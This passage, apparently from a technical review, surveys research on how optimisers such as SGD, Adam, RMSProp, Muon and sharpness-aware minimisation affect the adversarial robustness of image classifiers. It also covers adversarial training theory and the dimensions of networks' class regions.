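The unused frequency corresponds to the empty coordinates in the CIRCLES task. Adam did not change the weights on those coordinates because the empty directions lined up with the coordinate axes. A wave is spread over many pixels, so an unused frequency is tilted relative to those axes, and Adam can change the weight on it. Because of the data's geometry, the training examples hardly constrain some directions, and the optimiser helps determine how sensitive the network is in them. Ma and colleagues add that images with more pixels may have more unneeded frequencies.

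In real photographs, the high frequencies have a little energy. Gradient descent learns slowly there, while adaptive methods can take much larger steps. Haldar and colleagues, however, found that networks became more robust when they learned more from directions with little variance. The two findings are compatible if only some of these directions carry information that the classifier needs. In the example of birds and insects, learning faster from the beak moves the boundary away from the data, whereas extra weight on an unneeded frequency only gives an attacker something to exploit.

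For the deep networks, Ma and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the bounds for the individual layers. The SGD networks had the lowest bound on all seven datasets. On MNIST the bound was 3.8 for SGD, 5.8 for Adam and 6.2 for RMSProp, and on Caltech101 it was 18.5, 26.2 and 45.8, respectively.

These bounds are only loosely related to robustness. On CIFAR-100, the bounds for SGD and Adam differ by less than 4%, but the networks' average robust accuracy differs by 10 points. Between Adam and RMSProp, the network with the lower bound was more robust on five of seven datasets. One reason may be that multiplying the layers' bounds can greatly overestimate the true constant. Another is that the bound reflects only how fast the class scores can change, while the robustness radius also depends on the gap between them.

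### Unneeded frequencies and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a different reason for sensitivity to faint patterns. They define a non-robust feature as a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary images but that an attacker can reverse with a small change. In one experiment, they altered training images slightly until a network assigned them to a chosen class, then labelled them with that class and trained a new network on them. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person. The new network still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the classes of real images.

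An unneeded frequency of the kind in the three-number model doesn't help with prediction, so a different optimiser or starting point could improve robustness by setting its weight to zero, without reducing accuracy. A non-robust feature, however, does help with accuracy. Training to lower the loss therefore favours using it, whichever optimiser is used, and a network that ignores it may be less accurate.

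Ma and colleagues' removal test does not establish which kind the high frequencies in photographs are. Accuracy stayed high when the networks were trained without them, so the remaining frequencies are enough for accurate classification. But the high frequencies could still predict the label, perhaps by repeating information in the low ones. The SGD networks were slightly less accurate than both the Adam and RMSProp networks on six of the seven datasets, as expected if the adaptive methods had gained a little from fine detail. However, most of these gaps were under one percentage point, and on Fashion-MNIST the SGD network was both the most accurate and the most robust. Both kinds of sensitivity are probably present.

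### Khoury's earlier experiments

Khoury had already compared optimisers on deep networks, with less consistent results. The experiments used a small convolutional network for MNIST and an 18-layer one for CIFAR-10, and five optimisers: SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, Adagrad and RMSProp. The score was the area under the robustness curve, which is the average robust accuracy over all distances from zero to a chosen maximum. A perfect network would score 1. These are the scores after ordinary training:

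| Optimiser | MNIST, l-infinity | MNIST, l2 | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | CIFAR-10, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Adam | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Adagrad | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| RMSProp | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

SGD, with or without momentum, scored best in two columns, and an adaptive method scored best in the other two. Khoury concludes that non-adaptive methods consistently produce more robust models, but this conclusion relies on a further set of adversarially trained networks.

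RMSProp's lead on MNIST is the clearest difference. At an l-infinity distance of 0.2, its network classified 22% of the images correctly, compared with 7% for Adam's. The linear theory would suggest the opposite, since sign descent is the worst of the three steepest-descent methods against l-infinity attacks. Ma and colleagues also found the opposite, with their RMSProp network reaching only 7.3% accuracy at a distance of 0.1, far behind SGD.

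The two studies chose learning rates differently, which may account for some of this. Khoury kept the settings with the highest robustness score on validation images, and so compared the most robust networks one can get from each optimiser. Ma and colleagues kept the settings with the highest ordinary accuracy, as a practitioner who cares only about accuracy would. If RMSProp can produce a robust MNIST network at a learning rate that isn't the best for accuracy, only Khoury's procedure would select it. Khoury tried 5 settings for RMSProp on MNIST and 24 for SGD with momentum, so the search did not favour RMSProp.

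The attacks also differed. Khoury used a multi-step gradient attack with several step sizes and random restarts, along with an attack that needs no gradients, and counted an image as misclassified if any of them succeeded. This is more thorough than a single attack, but the methods of Croce and Hein might have found errors in the RMSProp network that these attacks missed, in which case its true robustness would be lower than Khoury measured. Settling this would require running both sets of attacks on the same network.

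On CIFAR-10 the differences are too small to interpret. A network with 90% accuracy up to a fifteenth of the maximum distance and zero accuracy beyond it would score 0.06. Khoury tested only one final network for each combination of optimiser, collection and norm, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Adagrad's lead under l2 attacks does not contradict Ma and colleagues, who did not test it. The three optimisers they did test all scored 0.17 under those attacks in Khoury's tests.

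For convolutional networks selected by accuracy, Ma and colleagues provide the stronger evidence, with more datasets and repeated runs. Khoury's MNIST result suggests that their ranking of the optimisers may depend on how the learning rate is chosen.

### Weight decay and AdamW

Ma and colleagues trained without weight decay, so their results do not cover AdamW, a common variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient. Weight decay should shrink the weights on unneeded frequencies, as it does the weights on empty coordinates. But how much it shrinks them depends on the learning rate, which is far lower for Adam than for SGD.

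For CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues started SGD at a learning rate of 0.2 and Adam at 0.0002, and reduced both tenfold twice during 200 passes through the data. On this schedule, with batches of 128 images and a penalty strength of 0.0005, a common choice for SGD, weight decay under SGD would remove about 98% of a weight that the data never changed. AdamW with PyTorch's default strength of 0.01 would remove only about 8%. If the mechanism Ma and colleagues propose is right, adding weight decay at these strengths could widen SGD's lead.

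### Muon and transformers trained from scratch

More recent work has added Muon to the comparison. In May 2026, Yan and colleagues described its effect on adversarial robustness as unexplored, and their experiments used adversarial training. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary training but tested the networks on corrupted images instead of adversarial examples.

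One study trained an 18-layer convolutional network and a small vision transformer on ImageNet with Muon, Adam and SGD, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimiser and repeating each run three times. The test images had 15 kinds of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, at five levels of severity. Muon had the highest average accuracy with both networks. It led in all four groups on the transformer, but SGD was slightly better for blur and digital effects on the convolutional network.

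The ranking of the other two optimisers depended on the architecture. SGD did better than Adam on the convolutional network, as in the noise tests of Ma and colleagues, but Adam did better on the transformer. The advantage of SGD over adaptive methods may therefore be specific to convolutional networks. Differences in accuracy on clean images could explain part of the reversal, because SGD often trains transformers less well. Corruptions are also a much weaker test than attacks, as the CIFAR-10 noise results showed.

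Ruan and colleagues also measured the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. In the transformer's last layer, this margin averaged 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. A larger margin improves robustness only if the scores do not also change faster with the input, so these figures alone do not determine a robustness radius.

A linear model with grouped classes offers a possible reason for Muon's larger margins. Beagles and retrievers, for example, are separate classes in the dog group. Each input has one component that identifies its group and another that identifies its class. Many classes share the group component, so gradient descent learns it faster and separates dogs from cars before it separates beagles from retrievers. Muon gives all directions of the gradient equal strength, so it learns the two components more evenly. At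 the same training loss, its average margin over the closest wrong class is larger than Adam's. It is also larger than gradient descent's unless the loss is extremely small. The proof uses idealised Muon, so it doesn't contradict the theorem of Wu and colleagues that practical Muon and gradient descent reach the same solution if training never ends.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes how an existing optimiser such as SGD computes its steps. It moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

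Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that SAM made networks more robust than standard training did, without reducing ordinary accuracy. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) confirms that SAM alone can improve robustness, although its designers intended it to improve ordinary accuracy.

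If a fully connected first layer has the weight matrix W, changing the input x by δ changes the layer's weighted sums by Wδ. A change to W of size |Wδ|/|x| can have exactly the same effect on that input. So if no change to W of size ρ alters a prediction, then no l2 change to the input up to ρ·|x| divided by the spectral norm of W alters it either. SAM trains towards the first condition but does not guarantee it, because it tries only one weight change per step.

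Wei and colleagues suggest SAM as a substitute for adversarial training that needs less computation in some situations. They note that the two methods use perturbations of different strengths and so balance accuracy and robustness differently.

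## Adversarial training with different optimisers and step sizes

In ordinary training, solutions that fit the data equally well can differ in robustness, and the optimiser affects which one training reaches. Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked examples, so two solutions with the same ordinary loss can have different adversarial losses. If only one solution minimises the adversarial loss, every optimiser that succeeds in minimising that loss must reach it. Khoury worked out when linear regression has only one such solution.

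### The loss under attack

Let r = w·x − y be a linear model's error on an example with input x and target y. An attacker who may change x by up to ε can move the output by up to ε‖w‖\* in either direction, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. The attacker moves it away from the target, so the size of the error grows from |r| to |r| + ε‖w‖\*. Squaring this, halving it and adding up over n examples gives the adversarial loss:

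½·Σr² + ε·‖w‖\*·Σ|r| + ½·n·ε²·‖w‖\*².

The first term is the ordinary loss. The last term penalises large weights, and for l2 attacks it is the ridge regression penalty. The middle term multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the errors, so the solution generally differs from that of ridge regression.

If the model fits every example exactly, only the last term remains, and the loss favours the fit with the smallest dual norm. The table shows this for the earlier problem with one training input, (2, 1), and a target of 5. All four fits have an ordinary loss of zero. These are their adversarial losses for attacks of size 1:

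| Weights | l1 attack | l2 attack | l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| (2.5, 0) | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| (1.67, 1.67) | 1.39 | 2.78 | 5.56 |
| (0, 5) | 12.50 | 12.50 | 12.50 |

For each attack, the fit with the lowest loss is the one with the largest robustness radius.

### One minimum for l2 attacks

The adversarial loss is convex because |r| + ε‖w‖\* is convex and never negative, and squaring such a function keeps it convex. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum, but a convex loss can have many equally good solutions.

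For l2 attacks, Khoury proved that the minimum is unique at every attack size if no weights fit the data exactly, and at all but one size if some do. When the labels are 1 and −1, the exceptional size is 1/‖w‖₂, where w is the exact fit with the smallest l2 norm. Every training example has this l2 radius under that fit.

In the example with one input, the exceptional attack size is 2.24, the l2 radius of the fit (2, 1). The minimum is at (2, 1) for weaker attacks and at (0, 0) for stronger ones, because under a stronger attack any nonzero weights add more to the loss through the attack than they remove by improving the fit. At 2.24 the two effects balance, and every point on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) has the same loss.

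In linear regression, the minimum of the l2 adversarial loss always lies in the span of the training inputs. Any component of the weights orthogonal to this span increases the l2 norm without changing the errors, so the adversarial loss penalises it and training removes it. Gradient descent without adversarial training never changes this component, which is why the networks that Melamed and colleagues studied stayed fragile in directions orthogonal to the span.

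Khoury concludes that any reasonable optimiser finds the same solution. More precisely, the optimiser must be guaranteed to minimise strictly convex functions, including those with kinks, and must not stop where the slope is nonzero. Sign gradient descent does not meet these conditions, as the same example shows when it starts at (0, 0) with an attack size of 1. The error contributes (2, 1) or −(2, 1) to the direction of the gradient, depending on which side of the line of exact fits the weights are on. The attack contributes only about (0.71, 0.71), too little to change either sign. Both weights therefore always move by the same amount, and they end up jumping back and forth across the line around (1.67, 1.67), the same point that sign gradient descent reached in ordinary training.

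In Adam and RMSProp, the running average that divides each gradient hardly changes between steps near the line, so the attack's small contribution can add up. With shrinking steps, both optimisers should drift along the line to (2, 1).

### Solutions the objective does not settle

A unique minimum need not be the max-margin solution. Khoury returned to the regression problem of Wilson and colleagues, in which gradient descent reaches the exact fit with the smallest l2 norm. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, this fit also minimises the adversarial loss for attack sizes up to about 1. If one class is c times as large as the other, the limit drops to about 2/(1 + c), which is 0.4 for a ratio of 4 to 1 and 0.2 for 9 to 1.

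The limit falls because the exact fit needs larger weights on the private features of the smaller class. If the outputs for those examples fall slightly short of their targets, the norm of the weights is smaller, which lowers the loss on every example. Once the attack is strong enough, this reduction outweighs the extra error on the smaller class.

For l-infinity attacks, the penalty uses the l1 norm of the weights, and Khoury expected that the minimum would often not be unique. For example, given a single training input of (1, 1) with a target of 2, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit exactly and have an l1 norm of 2, so their adversarial losses are equal at every attack size. The optimiser determines which of them training reaches, and this affects robustness to other attacks, since (1, 1) has an l2 radius of 1.41 and the other two have a radius of 1. Neighbouring pixels in photographs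 are nearly equal, so many different weights for a linear model of images could have nearly equal adversarial losses.

### Khoury's adversarially trained networks

No such theorem exists for deep networks, so Khoury compared optimisers by experiment, adding adversarial training to the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 described earlier. Each training step used a multi-step gradient attack. The scores are again the average robust accuracy over a range of distances:

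| Optimiser | MNIST, l-infinity | MNIST, l2 | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | CIFAR-10, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Adam | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Adagrad | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| RMSProp | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

Adversarial training raised every score. The gains were far larger than any difference between optimisers, except for l2 attacks on MNIST, where the gains were 0.05 to 0.15 and the optimisers had differed by up to 0.08 in ordinary training. On MNIST, adversarial training also narrowed the gap between the best and worst optimisers, from 0.11 to 0.05 for l-infinity attacks and from 0.08 to 0.05 for l2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the gap stayed at 0.04 for both kinds of attack, although this is a much smaller share of the higher scores after adversarial training.

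The differences were larger at particular distances. Against l-infinity changes of 0.3 on MNIST, the SGD network kept 91.5% accuracy and the Adagrad network kept 83.5%. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SGD with momentum kept 45%, while RMSProp kept 34%. SGD, with or without momentum, had the best score in all four columns, tied with RMSProp in one.

The consistent pattern is stronger evidence than any single gap, because each score again comes from one final network. Adversarial training took about ten times as long as ordinary training, so Khoury tried fewer learning rates for it, and a poorly tuned optimiser could score lower on robustness than it would with better tuning. The results are also dated, because later networks are considerably more robust.

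### When the optimiser and the attack use different norms

In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis and colleagues explain how the optimiser can still matter when the objective includes the attack. They prove that if some linear classifier can separate the training data even under attack, steepest descent on the adversarial exponential loss turns a linear classifier's weights towards a particular robust solution. Of all linear classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 under attack, this solution has the smallest weights in the optimiser's norm.

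This solution also minimises the sum of the optimiser's norm and a multiple of the attack's dual norm, subject only to fitting the unaltered examples. The multiple grows with the size of the attack. At the largest attack size that any linear classifier can withstand on all the training data, the optimiser's norm no longer matters and every optimiser reaches the same solution. Below that size, optimisers can reach different solutions that all withstand the attack on the training data but differ in how well they withstand it on new data.

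In practice, the most important mismatch is between gradient descent, which has an l2 bias, and l-infinity attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues bound the robust error on new data for solutions with a small l1 or a small l2 norm. Suppose the correct classifier uses only k of the d inputs, with weights of about 1. The part of the bound that comes from the attack is then proportional to k for the l1 solution and to √(kd) for the l2 solution. With 4 useful inputs out of 512, this part is about 11 times as large for the l2 solution. Because the bounds shrink with the square root of the number of examples, the l2 solution would need 128 times as much data to make up the difference. Without an attack, this part of the bound disappears and a mismatch does much less harm.

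These are upper bounds, and the actual errors can behave differently. If the correct classifier uses all the inputs about equally, the attack harms both solutions by about the same amount, according to the bounds. In simulations of this case with 512 inputs, gradient descent and coordinate descent performed similarly in ordinary training. But in adversarial training with few examples, the gap between robust accuracy on the training data and on new data was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. The matching norm is not always best. If the correct classifier uses all the inputs but most inputs are zero in any one example, the bounds are lower for the l2 solution even against l-infinity attacks, and coordinate descent had no advantage in simulations of this case.

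Changing the architecture can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. A linear model can represent the same classifiers if each weight is written as the difference of two squares. But gradient descent on the numbers being squared favours weights with a small l1 norm, much as in the earlier example where every weight was a square. In the simulations, gradient descent on this model did about as well as coordinate descent on the ordinary one.

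Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent for training neural networks under l-infinity attacks. They first trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units to tell handwritten 2s from 7s. In ordinary training the optimiser made little difference. In adversarial training with changes of up to 0.2, both optimisers reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent was 4.1 points better on test images, averaged over three runs. For convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent was better, and its lead was largest with few training images and strong attacks.

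An optimiser keeps the network's weights small in some norm, but robustness depends on the function those weights compute, and the architecture determines how the weights relate to the function. This explains how the ranking of optimisers can change between architectures, but not why it changed in this direction. In a linear model, sign descent gives the worst protection against l-infinity attacks, so the result for the ReLU networks differed from what the linear rule would suggest. No theory yet predicts which norm suits a convolutional network.

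### Constant steps and the robust direction

The theorem of Tsilivis and colleagues assumes infinitely small steps, and an earlier result for gradient descent required steps that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, removed the restriction to small steps for logistic regression under l-infinity attacks, again on data that a linear classifier can separate under attack. They showed that gradient descent with any constant step size converges in direction to the robust max-margin solution, which separates all the attacked versions of the training data with the largest l2 margin.

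Their example has two positive inputs, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and an attack size of 0.25. Ordinary training turns the weights towards (2, 1), whose l-infinity radius on the first input is 0.42. An attack can reduce that input's second coordinate to zero, so the coordinate adds nothing to the worst-case score. Adversarial training therefore turns the weights towards (1, 0), whose radius is 0.5 on both inputs.

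The direction of the weights converges very slowly. Its distance from the limit shrinks like ln(ln t)/ln t, where t is the number of steps, and Feng and Paudice proved that this rate is exact for the two-input example. The formula gives 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion, while the ordinary max-margin direction is only 0.46 away from the robust one. The step size does not change the limiting direction, but a network trained for a practical length of time may still be some way from it.

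### A loss that can stay high

On any fixed dataset of this kind, the adversarial loss falls roughly like 1/t. But Feng and Paudice also proved that no rate holds for all datasets. For any attack size c below 2 and any number of steps T above 64/c, they built a dataset on which the loss after T steps is above a value that depends only on c, whatever constant step size one uses. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, a well-chosen large step size can make the loss fall almost as fast as 1/T².

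The dataset has a single example, with one coordinate of 2 and 16T⁴ others each equal to 1/(4T²). An attacker can erase or reverse every small coordinate, so the best solution puts all its weight on the large one. Gradient descent nevertheless moves the weights on the small coordinates away from zero in its first step. The attack then pulls each of these weights back with a strength that does not depend on its size, so the next step overshoots zero and the weights keep oscillating.

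If the step size η is tiny, the useful weight barely grows in T steps. If η is large, that weight adds at most 4ηT to the score under attack, while the oscillating weights subtract at least ηcT²/2. For the values of T that the theorem allows, the oscillating weights subtract more than eight times what the useful weight adds. If training continues, the adversarial loss increases infinitely many times, whereas in ordinary logistic regression the loss eventually falls at every step.

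For an attack size of 1, the smallest such dataset has about 286 million small coordinates, far more than a typical image has values. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that training will stall on ordinary images. The example also depends on the optimiser, since the high dimension does harm here because gradient descent updates all the weights at once. Unless c is almost 2, the large coordinate has the largest gradient at every step, so greedy coordinate descent would change only its weight and leave the others at zero.

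### Sharpness under attack

Feng and Paudice measured the sharpness of neural networks, which is the curvature of the loss along the direction in weight space where it curves most. Along a direction with curvature s, a gradient step with step size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, the step overshoots so far that the distance grows. In ordinary training with the full dataset in every batch, sharpness typically rises to 2/η and then hovers there, a pattern called the edge of stability.

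In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, by contrast, sharpness rose at first, but then oscillated and declined to well below 2/η. Feng and Paudice found this in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and in a vision transformer, under both l2 and l-infinity attacks. Random changes to the images at every step did not have this effect, so the pattern is not simply a result of training on images that keep changing.

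They also analysed a model with two parameters. Without an attack, its final sharpness is close to 2/η, or 200 for a step size of 0.01. With an attack of size c, it is at most a constant times (η + c²). For the same step size and c = 0.1, this bound is 0.02 times the constant.

In ordinary training, the step size largely determines how sharp the final solution is, while in adversarial training the attack seems to reduce sharpness below the level the step size would otherwise set. This relates to the earlier finding that sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks flat solutions, improves robustness. But Feng and Paudice computed sharpness with the altered images held fixed, which leaves out any curvature that arises because the attack changes with the weights. Their measurements also don't show that the flatter networks are more robust.

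### Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions

Practical training uses SGD, whose steps depend on random examples, but in high dimensions this randomness can average out. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, proved this for ℓ₂ adversarial training on Gaussian data, with a fresh example at every step. As the dimension grows, the adversarial loss during training approaches a fixed curve, computable by solving a system of differential equations.

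For linear regression, the average adversarial loss has the same three terms as Khoury's formula. Adversarial training then follows almost the same path as ordinary training in which both the learning rate and an l2 penalty on the weights change over time. Both depend on a single ratio q, the length of the weight vector divided by the root-mean-square error. If γ is the original learning rate and δ the attack size, they are

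- learning rate: γ·(1 + 0.8·δ·q),
- penalty: (δ² + 0.8·δ/q) / (1 + 0.8·δ·q).

The number 0.8 is √(2/π), the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. Suppose δ is 0.1. When the weights are small and the errors are large, so that q is 0.1, the learning rate is almost unchanged and the penalty is 0.8. When the model fits well and q is 10, the learning rate is 80% higher and the penalty is 0.01. So the attack acts mainly as weight decay early in training and mainly as a higher learning rate later.

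If q settles, SGD ends at a ridge regression solution. In a direction where the data have variance v, the weight is v/(v + λ) times its correct value, where λ is the final penalty. For λ = 0.01, a direction of variance 1 keeps 99% of its weight and one of variance 0.001 keeps 9%. Adversarial training thus suppresses the directions with little variance, in which Ma and colleagues found adaptive methods too sensitive. It suppresses them whether or not they contain useful information, so it would also suppress a feature like the beak that distinguishes birds from insects.

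The final penalty depends on the learning rate, so the step size affects the solution even though the objective has a unique minimum. Sabelli also proved that no constant learning rate guarantees that the weights keep getting closer to that minimum. Under attack, some error remains on every example, so each new example moves the weights away again. In ordinary regression without noise, both the errors and the steps vanish at the best solution. These results assume a linear model and an attacker who always finds the worst change, and adaptive optimisers would need a separate analysis.

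### Why robustness takes more data

Too little training data, as well as the optimiser, can make robust accuracy much lower on new data than on training data. In Schmidt and colleagues' task of separating two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robustness requires on the order of √d examples. Khoury notes that this requirement holds for any algorithm and any kind of classifier.

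A simple learner shows where the √d comes from. Suppose the cloud centres are (1, …, 1) and (−1, …, −1), and every coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of d^(1/4)/2, which is 3.7 for d = 3,072. The learner multiplies each example by its label and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. Noise in the weights mostly cancels when the classifier scores a new point, so one example gives over 99.9% accuracy. An l-infinity attacker, however, can move every coordinate against the sign of its weight, so the noise adds up instead. The table shows the change needed to bring a typical point to the boundary:

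| Dimensions | 1 example | √d examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

Averaging over n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. For the noise to be small compared with the true weights of 1, n must grow in proportion to the noise variance, and therefore to √d. The theorem covers every algorithm, so no optimiser can avoid this requirement. But an optimiser with the right bias can avoid the extra penalty that Tsilivis and colleagues identified when only a few inputs matter. The difficulty of covering a surface with balls, which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell analysed, is also specific to one kind of learner.

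### Overfitting late in training

Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that during adversarial training, the robust error on test images falls and then rises, while the robust error on training images keeps falling. This robust overfitting differs from ordinary deep learning, where training long after a network fits its data often does little harm. Tsilivis and colleagues note that robust overfitting is typical, and that recent progress in robust accuracy relies mainly on very large amounts of synthetic training data. Stopping early can therefore produce a more robust network than training to convergence, so the length of training matters as well as the choice of optimiser.

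The optimiser may influence this overfitting too. In the experiment with 2s and 7s, robust test accuracy declined late in training under gradient descent but not under sign descent. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that an optimiser's implicit bias takes effect late, after the network fits the attacked training images, and can then help or harm robustness on new ones. Feng and Paudice's example is compatible with this, since its weights keep turning slowly long after the classifier withstands every training attack. But the direct evidence comes from small networks and one pair of digits, and larger image classifiers might overfit for other reasons.

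## How much of image space a trained classifier gives to each class

Robust accuracy measures how a network behaves close to its test images. Nearly all points in the unit cube are far from any photograph and look like static, but a classifier labels those too. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied how networks divide up the whole cube. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of images in the cube that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that adversarial examples exist because these sets extend in far too many directions.

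### Climbing from noise to a class

Salvatore and colleagues start from random pixel values to find an image that a network confidently classifies as a cat. They compute the gradient of the log probability of the cat class with respect to the pixels, move the image a step along it, and reset any value outside the range from 0 to 1. They repeat this until the probability passes 90%. Each random start gives one sample, and they collected up to a million per class. This is in effect a targeted attack on noise with no limit on the size of the change.

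It was harder to carry out on robust networks, and for some of them it needed momentum or added noise. It failed altogether for two combinations of network and class, including the horse class of the most robust network in the study.

They estimated the dimension of each set of samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main directions of variation:

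participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18, or 2. Three equal variances would give 3, and a single nonzero variance would give 1.

The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 1/2^d, which is a quarter in two dimensions and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. The method estimates d from the observed ratios. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with d, so it gives only lower bounds for the networks.

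### Cats in 3,060 dimensions

The table compares the participation ratios of class regions with those of natural images from the same classes. The first network is an ordinary one with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and zero robust accuracy.

| Network | Ambient dimension | Class regions | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
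| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The class-region figures in the last two rows are lower bounds because the estimates were still rising at the largest sample size. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the first network and about 20 for natural images.

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It converts images and texts into vectors and scores each pair by the cosine of the angle between them. Salvatore and colleagues defined a class region as all images that score at least 0.6 with a text such as "a photo of a bedroom". As a control, they used the meaningless text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Samples from every region looked like noise. The control's region had the same dimension as those of the real descriptions, within statistical error, so the high dimension does not come from how varied bedrooms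 are.

The threshold complicates the comparison with photographs because natural images typically score only about 0.3 with a vague description of what they show. CLIP's region for bedrooms therefore probably contains hardly any ordinary pictures of bedrooms.

### More robust networks have lower dimensions

If excess dimension causes fragility, more robust networks should have class regions with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. The participation ratio of the class regions fell as robust accuracy rose. It averaged about 250 for the most robust networks, still about 25 times the value for natural images. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

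The ratio varied widely between classes. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, it ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and samples from every class looked like noise. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and a person could recognise the animals in samples from all three classes. One sample that resembled a deer had started as random noise, and no photograph was used to make it. Samples from higher-dimensional regions of the same network were not recognisable.

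Samples from even the most robust networks had only a limited resemblance to natural images. The main directions in which the samples varied matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

Salvatore and colleagues also predicted that regions with fewer dimensions would be farther from a random point. They measured the squared l2 distance between each noise image and the sample it led to. This distance was close to zero for the regions with the most dimensions and about 600 for those with the fewest. The distances were slightly shorter when they started from photographs of other classes, but the pattern was the same.

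### An ellipsoid with more and more dimensions

A simple model shows why the dimension of a class region could affect its distance from a starting image. Suppose the region is a filled ellipsoid that extends in only d of the cube's D dimensions. Its centre and the starting image are both random points in the cube, so the difference between them in each coordinate has a variance of 1/6.

The ellipsoid has no width in the other D − d directions, and the image has to cover the whole difference there, which adds (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre and only has to cover whatever lies beyond the ellipsoid's surface. Salvatore and colleagues approximate the ellipsoid by a sphere and get

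squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, the distances from its centre to its surface along each main direction.

In Salvatore and colleagues' example, the semi-axes are spread evenly between 6 and 30, which makes the sphere's radius R about 19.3. For D = 3,072, the squared distance is 510 if d is 10 and 345 if d is 1,000. If the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives 11, but they report about 50. Their figure appears to be right, since calculating the squared distance to the ellipsoid directly gives about 52. The formula's result is too low because the sphere ignores how little the ellipsoid extends along its short axes.

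Even after the drop from 510 to 52, the region is too far away for a typical attack to reach. A squared distance of 52 is an l2 distance of 7.2, whereas changing every pixel value by 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, moves an image only 1.74.

The model also can't explain the measured average squared distance of 600, because the most it can produce is 512, the average for two random points in the cube. The measured figure is probably higher because gradient ascent pushes many pixel values to 0 or 1, and the average squared distance from a random point to a corner of the cube is 1,024.

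In this model, adding dimensions reduces the distance only because each new dimension adds a long axis. A ball of radius 1 also has all 3,072 dimensions, but its squared distance from a random point is about 468, only slightly less than that of a single point.

### Spread is not volume

Salvatore and colleagues infer from the dimensions that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than people would. This is a claim about volume, but the participation ratio measures only how evenly a set is spread over its directions. A cube with sides of 0.1 has the same participation ratio as the unit cube, 3,072, but only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the volume.

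The ratio can fall even as a set grows. If we take random noise and add variation with a variance of 6 along each of ten directions, the set becomes no narrower in any direction, but the ratio drops from 3,072 to about 255. That is close to the average for the most robust networks.

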